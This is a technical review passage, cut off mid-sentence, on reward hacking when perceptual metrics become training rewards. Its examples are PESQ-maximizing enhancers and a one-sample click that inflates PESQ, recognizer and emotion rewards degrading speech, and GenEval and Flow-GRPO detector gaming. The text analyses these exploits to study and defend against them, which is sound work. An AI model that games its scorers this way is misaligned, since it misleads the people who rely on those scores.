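PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) became an international telephone standard in 2001. It compares a degraded recording with the clean original after matching the degraded recording's loudness and timing to the original's. It converts both into an approximation of what the ear receives, adds up the differences over time and frequency, and turns the total into a predicted mean opinion score, the average rating listeners would give. The standards body has since withdrawn PESQ in favor of its successor, POLQA, but researchers who work on speech enhancement, or removing noise from recordings, still use PESQ more than any other measure.

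Researchers ranked enhancement networks by PESQ, so they had a reason to train on it too. PESQ isn't differentiable, and they found three ways around this. Some used reinforcement learning, which needs only the score. Others rewrote PESQ with differentiable operations. A third group trained a second network to imitate PESQ and followed that network's gradient. In MetricGAN (2019), the best-known system of this kind, the second network keeps training on the true PESQ scores of the enhancer's latest outputs. This helps correct the second network's errors in imitating PESQ, but the network also learns any flaws in PESQ itself.

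de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, took the third way to find out what such training does to the sound. They trained one network design, with about 30 million weights, on different objectives. The baseline minimized squared error against the clean recording. The "PESQetarian" maximized a differentiable version of PESQ. A third network maximized PESQ while also maximizing distortion, to expose loopholes.

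The table gives results for the first two on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of noisy speech. SI-SDR measures how strong the clean signal is relative to distortion, in decibels. DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings without a reference recording. Higher is better for every measure except word errors, which are mistakes made by a speech recognizer.

| Measure, as reported by de Oliveira and colleagues | Noisy input | Squared error | PESQetarian |
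|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| SI-SDR | 8.4 | 18.8 | −19.8 |
| DNSMOS | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| Word errors | 8.3% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have been state of the art. But in a blind test, ten audio experts rated its output worst, below the unprocessed noisy recordings, and rated the squared-error network's output best of the three. The PESQetarian had added high-pitched artifacts. The speech recognizer still transcribed the words about as accurately as before, so checking only word errors would not have revealed the damage.

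### A click that fools PESQ

The third network produced a very loud click at the start of each recording. De Oliveira and colleagues reproduced the click without a network by replacing the first audio sample of each noisy file with the number 666. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, a score that would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard in June 2024.

They traced the trick to the step that matches loudness, which adds up the squares of all the samples. Three seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second contain 48,000 samples. If their typical amplitude is 0.05, on a scale where ordinary samples lie between −1 and 1, their squares add up to 48,000 × 0.05² = 120. The click alone adds 666², or 443,556. Matching the total to that of the clean recording then turns everything down about 60-fold, including the noise, so PESQ greatly underestimates the disturbance. The click is left out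 of the comparison because it is the first sample, which the next step multiplies by zero.

Like VMAF's contrast bonus, this exploit comes from a single operation, and a small change to that operation stops it. De Oliveira and colleagues replaced the sum with a value based on the 85th percentile of the squared samples, which a single click hardly affects. The modified score still had a correlation of 0.973 with PESQ. But the PESQetarian doesn't use the click, and the researchers found no comparable fix for its artifacts. A listener had to describe what was wrong with them, while the click is visible in the waveform.

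Another experiment removed the network and adjusted every sample of six noisy recordings directly, leaving the ends fixed to prevent clicks. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and every other measure worsened too. The clean recording was the reference, so copying it would have been a perfect solution, but the optimization didn't reach it. On some recordings the true PESQ eventually fell while its differentiable version kept improving, so late in the search the optimization was exploiting differences between the two.

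Newer quality predictors are neural networks, and they vary widely in how easily an optimizer can raise their scores. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) trained attackers to alter speech slightly using only the predictor's scores. An attack counted as a success if the predicted rating rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse. The attacks succeeded on 90% of recordings against NISQA, 21% against SSL-MOS, 14% against DNSMOS and 6% against UTMOS. However, earlier attacks that used UTMOS's gradient severely degraded clean speech without lowering its score, so the low rate here doesn't make it safe.

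When Alavi and Williamson trained an enhancer on SSL-MOS, the reward rose by 0.26 and PESQ, which was now the held-out evaluator, fell by 0.23. NISQA rose by 0.34, so judging by NISQA, the damage would have looked like progress. They ran no listening test, and two other predictors rated the changes made by the attacks on SSL-MOS as marginal.

### Speech recognizers as rewards

A generator that reads text aloud has no reference recording to match, so developers often transcribe its output with a frozen speech recognizer and reward the generator when the transcript matches the text.

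In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) did this with a Korean speech generator for call centers, using score-only reinforcement learning. The recognizer made fewer errors afterwards, but the voice became nearly monotone. In blind comparisons, 27 people cast 596 votes for the more natural of two recordings. The table converts the votes to Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time.

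| Training, as reported by Shin and colleagues | Character errors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Recognizer reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| Recognizer and speaker-similarity reward | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

People ranked the recognizer-trained generator last of the nine systems they compared. Its solution is degenerate because the recognizer correctly scores the words as clear, but the reward has no term for natural pitch. Every run also included a likelihood term in the reward, so the recognizer may not be the only cause.

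To fix this, the researchers replaced the automatic reward with human preferences. In each round, people chose the better recording in each of 200 pairs, and training made recordings like the preferred ones more likely. This avoided the collapse into a monotone voice, but only the second-round generator beat the original, and its 40-point lead means it would win only about 56% of comparisons. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that preference training avoids the collapse than that it improved the voice.

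A recognizer can also miss pronunciation errors in Japanese, because kanji often have several readings and an ordinary recognizer may write the right character even when the generator has misread it. In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the generator with a recognizer that writes kana, which spell out the sounds. The error rate on the tested kanji readings was 7.17%, compared with 9.65% after training with an ordinary recognizer. A recognizer not used in training confirmed the improvement, with 11.52% against 14.78%.

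But the more sensitive reward had a side effect. Without a KL penalty, the average output more than doubled in length within a few thousand steps, and with the penalty it stayed close to normal. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) describes a similar tendency for generators to slow down so that recognizers make fewer mistakes. Its reward subtracts a penalty for differing from the median length of the outputs in the same group:

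$$R_i=-\left|\frac{|o_i|-T_m}{T_m}\right|$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of output $i$ and $T_m$ is the median. This discourages unusually long outputs. It has less force against a gradual slowdown of the whole group, because the median would rise as well.

### Speaker verifiers and emotion recognizers

A speaker verifier turns a voice into an embedding, and developers reward a generator when the embedding of its speech is close to that of the person it is imitating. Shin and colleagues added such a reward to try to restore natural pitch. Similarity rose, but the generator often kept producing speech after the end of the text, which helps explain the 42.63% error rate.

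*FlexiVoice* (2026) identifies another problem with this reward. Speaker embeddings also reflect pitch and emotion, so angry or happy generated speech scores as less similar to a calm sample of the same voice. Training on similarity together with an emotion reward helped little and sometimes made results worse. Replacing the similarity score with a verifier's yes-or-no judgment of whether the speaker was the same improved results significantly. Once the verifier accepts the voice, matching the sample's emotion brings no further reward.

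In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a generator with an emotion recognizer's gradient and found that it raised its reward by adding mouth clicks and harsh bursts like "p" and "b" sounds. Twenty listeners rated its emotional expression at 3.65 out of 5, up from 3.27 before training, and its naturalness at 3.61, compared with 3.65 before. The difference in naturalness is within the margin of error, so the average ratings alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

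Combining rewards can work. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that training on a single reward often damaged other qualities, so they combined a recognizer, a speaker verifier and DNSMOS. They divided each reward by its standard deviation within the batch so that the one with the widest spread wouldn't dominate. Listeners preferred the results on two speech generators. Zhu and colleagues checked sound quality only with automatic predictors, including UTMOS and DNSMOS, so their experiment can't rule out a loss of natural intonation like the one Shin and colleagues' listeners heard.

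## Object detectors and text readers as rewards for image generators

Image generators sometimes draw three apples when the prompt asks for four, or misspell the words on a sign. Developers can check for both errors automatically, using an object detector (a network that finds and names the objects in a picture) to count the apples and a text reader to transcribe the sign. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls such checks verifiable rewards because a prompt like "four apples" has a right answer, unlike "a beautiful photo". The reward still depends on how well the frozen detector or text reader recognizes what the generator draws.

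### How GenEval marks a picture

Many of these rewards follow the rules of GenEval, a benchmark from Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023). Its 553 prompts, such as "a photo of a blue carrot", are built from templates. They ask for one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, an object in a given color, two objects in a given relative position, or two objects in different colors. The objects come from the 80 categories of COCO, a collection of labeled photographs.

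GenEval uses Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO, to outline the objects in each picture, then applies fixed rules to the outlines. It normally accepts any detection with a confidence above 0.3. For counting it requires 0.9, because the detector reports too many objects when a picture contains several of the same kind. The stricter threshold raised agreement with people from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

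For position, GenEval compares the centers of the two objects' bounding boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. For color, it crops the picture to one object, paints the background gray, and uses CLIP to choose the best caption from a list such as "a photo of a red apple" and "a photo of a green apple". On prompts with two colored objects, cropping and masking the background raised the kappa from 0.01 to 0.49, evidently because they stopped CLIP from picking up colors from the rest of the picture. A picture counts as correct only if it passes every rule for its prompt. The GenEval score is the share of correct pictures, averaged over the six categories.

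Ghosh and colleagues collected five human judgments on each of 1,200 images, which came from two generators and a search of web images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among the annotators. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIP's similarity score, with a threshold tuned for each category, agreed with the annotators on 80% of all the images. GenEval's detector therefore had a small advantage overall, but its advantage on counting was 22 percentage points.

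Ghosh and colleagues also describe typical errors. The background can show through an object with holes and confuse the color check, overlapping objects of the same kind can merge into one detection, and the detector often fails on clip art. GenEval can count people but not fingers, because the detector has no category for them. As with LPIPS, none of the agreement figures come from images optimized for the score.

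### Rewards for counts and lettering

GenEval marks a picture right or wrong, which tells a generator little about how close it came. Liu and colleagues therefore give partial credit. If the prompt asks for $N_{\text{ref}}$ objects and the detector finds $N_{\text{gen}}$, the reward is

$$r = 1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

If the prompt asks for four apples and the image contains three, the generator receives a reward of 0.75. For prompts that specify position or color, it receives part of the reward if the number of objects is right and the rest if the position or color is also right.

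The reward for lettering uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. With $N_e$ the edit distance between the text in the picture and the requested text, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ now the number of characters requested,

$$r=\max\!\Big(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\Big)$$

A sign that reads "BAKRY" instead of "BAKERY" needs one insertion to correct, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The formula has no term for the size of the letters or for the rest of the scene, so it does not penalize the failure that Wang and colleagues saw in FLUX.1, where lettering grew until it crowded out the picture.

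### Adding noise to the generator

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching generator. During its original training, flow matching mixes a clean image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$,

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

and a network learns the velocity $v=x_1-x_0$. To make a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the velocity back to $t=0$. The starting noise completely determines the result. This is a problem for score-only reinforcement learning, which needs random variations to compare and a probability for each sampling step that it can raise or lower.

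Liu and colleagues' method, Flow-GRPO, adds fresh noise at every step and removes some of the old noise to compensate. For a step of size $h$,

$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\Big[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat x_1\Big]+\sigma_t\sqrt h\,\epsilon,\qquad \hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the fresh noise and $\hat x_1$ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the image. With small steps, adding fresh noise doesn't change the distribution of images at each noise level. The amount of noise is $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. The researchers used $a=0.7$ because 0.1 produced too little variation to learn from quickly, and very large values ruined the images and reduced the reward to zero.

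For each prompt, the generator makes 24 pictures. Each picture's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, in a group of four pictures with rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the steps that led to the first picture more likely and those that led to the last less likely, and limits how far one update can shift the probabilities.

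This scaling can magnify the detector's mistakes late in training. Suppose all 24 pictures show four apples, but the detector misses one apple in one of them. That picture scores 0.75 and gets an advantage of −4.8, while the others score 1 and get +0.2. The update pushes the generator strongly away from a correct picture, and whatever made the missed apple hard to detect becomes less common.

Liu and colleagues used 10 sampling steps during training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast. With fewer steps, the pictures had blurry details and shifted colors, but comparing them within a group still gave a useful signal.

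The KL penalty has a simple form here. Each step of the trained generator and of the reference model follows a Gaussian distribution with the same variance, so the divergence between them depends only on the difference in their velocities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac h2\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{\sigma_t}\Big)^2\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Flow-GRPO subtracts this penalty, multiplied by 0.04, when it trains on GenEval or on lettering.

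### What the training achieved

The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. The score for position improved most, from 24% to 99%, and the score for counting rose from 50% to 95%. In a separate run on prompts for signs, text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. The training prompts for GenEval came from the benchmark's own templates, but the researchers removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that differed only in the order of the objects.

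Some of the improvement carried over to new requests. In a run that trained on 60 kinds of object, the score on 20 others rose from 64% to 90%. After training on groups of two to four objects, accuracy on groups of five or six rose from 13% to 48%. These tests used the same detector as training, so any learned image features that suit that detector would carry over too. On T2I-CompBench++, a broader benchmark, the score for object positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for object counts rose from 0.593 to 0.675, while the score for textures fell slightly.

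To check for reward hacking, Liu and colleagues generated images from DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, and scored them with networks not used in these training runs. These included DeQA, which rates distortions and damaged textures, and ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. The researchers also repeated the training without the KL penalty.

| Training, as reported by Liu and colleagues | Reward task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
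|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |

Training without the penalty badly damaged image quality but gave the same GenEval score as training with it, so the damage can't be detected from the reward alone. The text reward showed the same pattern, with less damage. In a third experiment, with the preference score PickScore as the reward, quality held up without the penalty, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results.

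Liu and colleagues conclude that "very little reward hacking occurred" with the penalty, though they acknowledge that it still occurred on certain prompts. They also argue that the penalty does more than early stopping would. Stopping early would leave the reward lower, whereas the penalized run eventually reached the same reward as the unpenalized one and kept its picture quality, although it needed more training.

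Flow-GRPO was also the standard method in Wang and colleagues' test of FLUX.1, and it did less well there. Flow-GRPO and their own method, GDRO, both reached a reading score of 0.87, but GDRO's pictures won 33.81% of the human votes for quality and Flow-GRPO's won only 17.86%. The untrained generator's pictures won 33.10%. So two generators with the same text accuracy can differ greatly in how much picture quality they have lost.

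Wang and colleagues also describe a Flow-GRPO run on GenEval as "severely hacked" at a score of 0.89, lower than the 0.95 that Liu and colleagues reached. By that point, one of UnifiedReward's three scores had risen from the untrained generator's 3.30 to 3.45, and the other two had fallen from 3.62 to 3.51 and from 3.24 to 3.09. These declines are small for severe hacking, so either the label is too strong or UnifiedReward fails to detect much of the damage.

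### Flaws that leave the reward unchanged

Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that automatic scorers miss a lot. They trained the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps per run. The rewards came from Grounding DINO, a detector that can look for any object named in text; HPS, which predicts human preferences; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. A further run combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

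Much like the detector, ORM gave plain, centered pictures with less variety and realism. The HPS run on the smaller generator began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The combined reward gave steadier gains on both kinds of measure, but the colors stayed oversaturated, as with HPS alone, because training still favored increases in HPS. Warped objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies appeared under all four rewards.

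The scorers' results on the researchers' 202 pairs of clean and faulty pictures help explain why no reward prevented this. The table shows how often each scorer rated the clean picture higher, rated both the same, or rated the faulty one higher.

| Scorer, as reported by Hong and colleagues | Clean preferred | Tie | Faulty preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
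| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

Grounding DINO gave the clean picture a higher score in 46 of the 59 pairs where the two scores differed. But in another 143 pairs, it gave both pictures the same score. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", for instance, a clean picture and a malformed one both received the maximum of 1.0.

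The detector is correct in most of these ties, since a malformed bird above a pair of scissors still satisfies the prompt. But this means that changes to the generator's weights that improve counts and positions can also deform objects without lowering the reward. A KL penalty discourages such damage because it applies to every departure from the reference model, including those that don't affect the detector's output. That fits the large difference in quality between Liu and colleagues' two GenEval runs.

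The table also weakens the evidence for "very little reward hacking". Liu and colleagues used four scores to check for damage, including DeQA and the aesthetic score. On these pairs, DeQA did no better than chance and the aesthetic score did worse. A fall in DeQA from 4.07 to 2.77 is still a clear sign of damage, but a score that stays near 4 is little evidence against malformed hands or fused objects, and Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the pictures.

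### Adding a reward for undamaged pictures

Hong and colleagues then built a scorer for the missing property, called ArtifactReward. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with its weights unchanged. The model answers whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The wording of the question matters, so an automatic procedure improved it. It tried a question on about 200 labeled pictures, collected the mistakes, generated new wordings to correct them, kept the best and repeated. The initial question was about artifacts that look unrealistic. An optimized version listed irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and included an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

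ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, with two ties. This result may overstate how well ArtifactReward detects unfamiliar faults, because the procedure had tuned the question on the same kind of picture. When the researchers added it to the other rewards during training, the pictures had fewer visible artifacts and more natural colors. They measured the change with WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures. The table gives the WISE realism scores without and with ArtifactReward.

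| Reward, as reported by Hong and colleagues | Realism, 1B generator | Realism, 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.475 → 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.517 → 0.630 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.570 → 0.647 |

By this measure, even the flawed rewards made the smaller generator's images more realistic. The larger generator's images were better to begin with and had more room to get worse, and training on HPS or Grounding DINO alone made them less realistic. The combined reward avoided that decline, but ArtifactReward improved realism considerably more in every run.

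The aesthetic score of the smaller HPS-trained generator fell from 0.612 to 0.547, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color. Agreement with the prompt didn't improve in the larger generator trained on both rewards. GPT-4o is also a vision-language model, so it could make some of the same mistakes as Qwen. Human votes would be stronger evidence. ArtifactReward is itself a frozen perception model, so a generator trained on it for long enough might learn to exploit it too.

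*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* takes the same approach, with narrow checks for more specific faults. These include garbled lettering, which some of its reward models had encouraged, and a drift toward photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. But Qwen3.6-27B both runs these checks and scores the main checklist of prompt requirements, so a flaw it can't detect could pass both.

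### When the detector falls behind

GenEval has also become less accurate for a reason unrelated to training generators on it. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments on pictures that eight generators made from GenEval's prompts. Six of the eight generators are shown here.

| Generator, as reported by Kamath and colleagues | GenEval score | Correct according to people |
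|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human scores for the generators that existed when it appeared. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the gap had grown to 17.7 points. GenEval also scores Qwen-Image 6 points higher than Gemini, whereas people rate Gemini slightly higher. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, which is far less than the error.

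Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector learned what objects look like from COCO's photographs, and newer generators draw them differently. In one example, it labeled a dining table as a bench. The position rules cause errors too. GenEval will probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

When a generator exploits the detector, the score is too high because the detector accepts pictures that people would reject, whereas drift makes the score too low. In Kamath and colleagues' study, the score was too low for every generator except Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the 17.7-point gap is evidence of an outdated detector rather than reward hacking.

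A smaller audit in *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) found the same kind of error. GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected and judged that 190 of them (83.7%) matched their prompts, including all 16 rejected pictures of two objects and 35 of the 41 that had failed on counting. GenEval had missed some stop signs and baseball bats, and had classified a red apple as pink. The 227 rejections came from 2,212 pictures, so accepting the 190 would raise the share counted as correct from about 90% to 98%. But GPT-5.5 checked only rejected pictures, so the audit doesn't measure how many accepted ones were wrong.

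### What a score of 95% means

These errors make Flow-GRPO's 95% harder to interpret. Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the most similar model in Kamath and colleagues' study is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. GenEval counted about 90% as many of Large's pictures correct as people did. If the same ratio holds for Medium, even a generator that got every prompt right in Medium's usual style would score only about 90%. A score of 95% would then suggest that training also made objects easier for the detector to recognize.

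This may be harmless, because an apple that is easy for a detector to find is often easy for people to see too. It also helps explain the plain, centered compositions that Hong and colleagues saw. An outdated detector gives some correct but unusual pictures a lower reward, so training on it will tend to make the generator produce fewer of them. Drift that would only distort a benchmark's scores can therefore change what a generator draws once the benchmark becomes a reward.

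Most of Flow-GRPO's 32-point gain is probably real, because the errors for comparable generators are only 5 to 7 points, and counting and position also improved on another benchmark. The share that comes from exploiting the detector is unknown. To measure it, people would have to count and locate the objects in pictures from the same generator before and after training. Kamath and colleagues instead compared different released generators, and Liu and colleagues relied on automatic scores.

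A high GenEval score has also become less impressive. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. A method from one of them reached 98% within 1,000 training steps. *GARDO* (2025) reached 95% in 400 steps and, like Flow-GRPO, used scores outside the training reward to look for reward hacking. In Mun and colleagues' tests, FLUX.2-Klein-9B scored 85.0% with one picture per prompt and 96.4%, without further training, when a vision-language model chose the best of 32.

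When Kamath and colleagues gave generators more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of the pictures correct for each of FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The prompts are too easy for current generators, so GenEval 2 has 800 harder ones, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Each has three to ten requirements, counting every object, attribute, number and relation as one. People judged that the best generator satisfied 85.3% of the individual requirements, but only 35.8% of its pictures satisfied every requirement in their prompts.

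GenEval 2 also replaces the detector with Soft-TIFA, which puts a separate question about each requirement to a vision-language model. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer for requirement $i$, the score for a picture with $N$ requirements is the geometric mean

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

which falls sharply when any one probability is close to zero. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, Soft-TIFA distinguished correct pictures from incorrect ones with a score of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for a method that asks one question about the whole prompt. The single-question method became less reliable for generators newer than the vision-language model behind it. Soft-TIFA declined less, although Kamath and colleagues expect that it could drift too.

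Soft-TIFA overestimates how often generators satisfy a whole prompt, whereas GenEval underestimates it. Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6%, while people judged only 31.0% of the pictures fully correct, and it overrated the other seven generators as well. This is partly because the geometric mean still gives partial credit. A picture with nine requirements at 0.98 and one at 0.05 is almost certainly wrong, but it scores 0.73. Partial credit can help a generator learn, as it did in Flow-GRPO, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how many pictures are right.

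Mun and colleagues' method, EPIC, uses perception models to guide a search without changing the generator's weights. Detectors, a depth estimator and an image-text network check each requirement in the prompt, and EPIC then edits the image or generates a new one. With at most 32 images or edits per prompt, EPIC raised the Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 71.5%, while choosing the best of 32 images reached 41.6%.

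GPT-5.6 Sol checked 1,000 of the decisions behind these searches. When EPIC's tools marked a requirement as satisfied, they were right 91.7% of the time, but they detected only 61.8% of the satisfied requirements. The search therefore spends many attempts on pictures that were already correct. On DrawBench prompts, 25 volunteers compared EPIC's pictures with those of four alternatives, including the generator alone. They showed no statistically significant preference for or against EPIC in visual quality or in how well the pictures matched the prompts. DrawBench has fewer prompts of the kind that EPIC is designed for, so this result doesn't contradict the gain on GenEval 2, but that gain was scored by a vision-language model.

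## Optical-flow estimators as rewards for motion

Developers who want to reward movement usually use an optical-flow estimator, which compares two frames, because an object detector can count the apples in a frame but can't detect whether one falls realistically. The most common estimator is RAFT, which Zachary Teed and Jia Deng introduced in 2020.

### What RAFT measures and what it ignores

RAFT (Recurrent All-Pairs Field Transforms) takes two frames and returns a displacement $u(p)$ for every pixel position $p$ in the first. Position $p$ in the first frame and position $p+u(p)$ in the second should show the same point of the scene. If a ball moves 5 pixels to the right and 2 down while the camera stays still, the correct flow is (5, 2) at each of the ball's pixels and (0, 0) elsewhere. The network compares every location in one frame with every location in the other, then refines its estimate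 over repeated passes. The whole calculation is differentiable, so a developer can compute the gradient of a flow-based score with respect to the pixels.

The two matching points often differ in color because a cloud passes or a lamp flickers between the frames. A flow network that required equal colors would fail on much ordinary video, so these networks learn to match points despite such changes. RAFT also leaves out much that matters when judging a video. It compares only two frames, so one estimate can't show whether an object keeps moving in the same direction. Its output is the same whether the scene slides past the camera or the camera pans across the scene, and it doesn't indicate whether a movement is physically possible.

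### Moving an object without changing its color

The tolerance for color caused trouble when Geng and Owens (2024), in *Motion Guidance*, used RAFT to edit still images. Their user supplies a picture $x^*$ and a flow field $f$ that specifies where each pixel should go, for example 50 pixels to the left for everything on a teapot. RAFT, written $F$ here, then guides Stable Diffusion toward a new picture $x$ with the requested flow relative to the old one:

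$$L_{\text{flow}}(x)=\lVert F(x^*,x)-f\rVert_1$$

RAFT was trained only on clean images, so Geng and Owens apply it to the denoiser's one-step estimate of the clean image, as other guidance methods do with classifiers.

With this loss alone, objects generally moved to the right place but tended to change color or texture. The flow loss was still low, because RAFT had measured the movement correctly and tolerated the new color. In some cases the picture failed altogether. Geng and Owens therefore added a second loss, which uses the estimated flow to pull each pixel of the new picture back to where it came from and compares the colors:

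$$L_{\text{color}}(x)=\lVert x^*-\mathrm{warp}\big(x,F(x^*,x)\big)\rVert_1$$

The sampler minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. A mask switches off the color loss wherever the moved object covers the background, since those background pixels have no counterpart in the new picture. Without the mask, moved objects blended into the background or took on its color.

Neither loss is enough on its own. The unedited picture has a color loss of zero, because nothing has moved and every color matches. So when Geng and Owens removed the flow loss for comparison, they had to use the requested flow $f$ in the color loss in place of RAFT's estimate. Objects then moved correctly, but the sampler invented things, such as half an apple, in the areas the objects had left. The flow loss has a gradient in those areas, but the color loss does not.

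The evidence for this is a handful of example pictures, with no count of how often each failure occurred. RAFT was also hard to optimize through, and the method needed repeated denoising steps and a limit on the size of the gradient to work reliably. For each main example, Geng and Owens generated several pictures and kept the one with the lowest loss. They put randomly chosen results in an appendix.

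### Comparing the flow with a simulated fall

A video generator needs a target flow for every pair of frames, and users can't draw those by hand. *PISA Experiments* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2025) took its target flows from a physics simulator. The task was to turn a picture of an object in midair into a video of it falling and landing. Commercial generators did badly at this, often producing videos in which the object never moved.

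The researchers started with Open-Sora, an open video generator, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 simulated falls of two seconds each. They then continued with reward-gradient fine-tuning. The flow reward is

$$R=-\lvert V_{\text{gen}}-V_{\text{sim}}\rvert$$

where $V_{\text{gen}}$ is RAFT's flow for the generated video and $V_{\text{sim}}$ its flow for the simulated one. A depth reward compares the two videos in the same way, using a network that estimates each pixel's distance from the camera. A segmentation reward uses SAM 2, a network that outlines objects, and measures how well the object's outline in the generated video overlaps with the simulated outline.

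The table gives results on 361 real videos of falling objects and on simulated videos with objects and backgrounds that weren't in the training data. Position error is the average distance between the centers of the generated and true objects. Overlap is the area the two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together.

| Training, as reported by Li, Michel and colleagues | Position error, real | Overlap, real | Position error, unseen simulated | Overlap, unseen simulated |
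|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Open-Sora | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| Fine-tuned on simulated falls | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| With segmentation reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| With flow reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| With depth reward | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. The flow reward then lowered the position error by another 12% on real videos and 21% on unseen simulated ones, but it also cut overlap by 45% on the simulated videos and by much less on the real ones. An object can follow the right path and still overlap poorly with the true one if it shrinks, changes shape or disappears for part of the clip. That would fit what RAFT ignores, but the researchers don't explain the drop. When another team later tested the same flow reward on a wider range of simulated motions, overlap rose by 7%.

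The segmentation reward did roughly the opposite, improving overlap everywhere but slightly worsening position on the unseen objects. Li, Michel and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a developer can choose the reward that targets the property they need to improve. It also shows that optimizing for one reward does little to preserve the properties that reward doesn't measure.

Matching a reference rules out the laziest solution, since a motionless video has the wrong flow. But a single picture doesn't fully determine how an object should fall. At time $t$, an object dropped from height $Y_0$ at distance $Z$ appears in the picture at height

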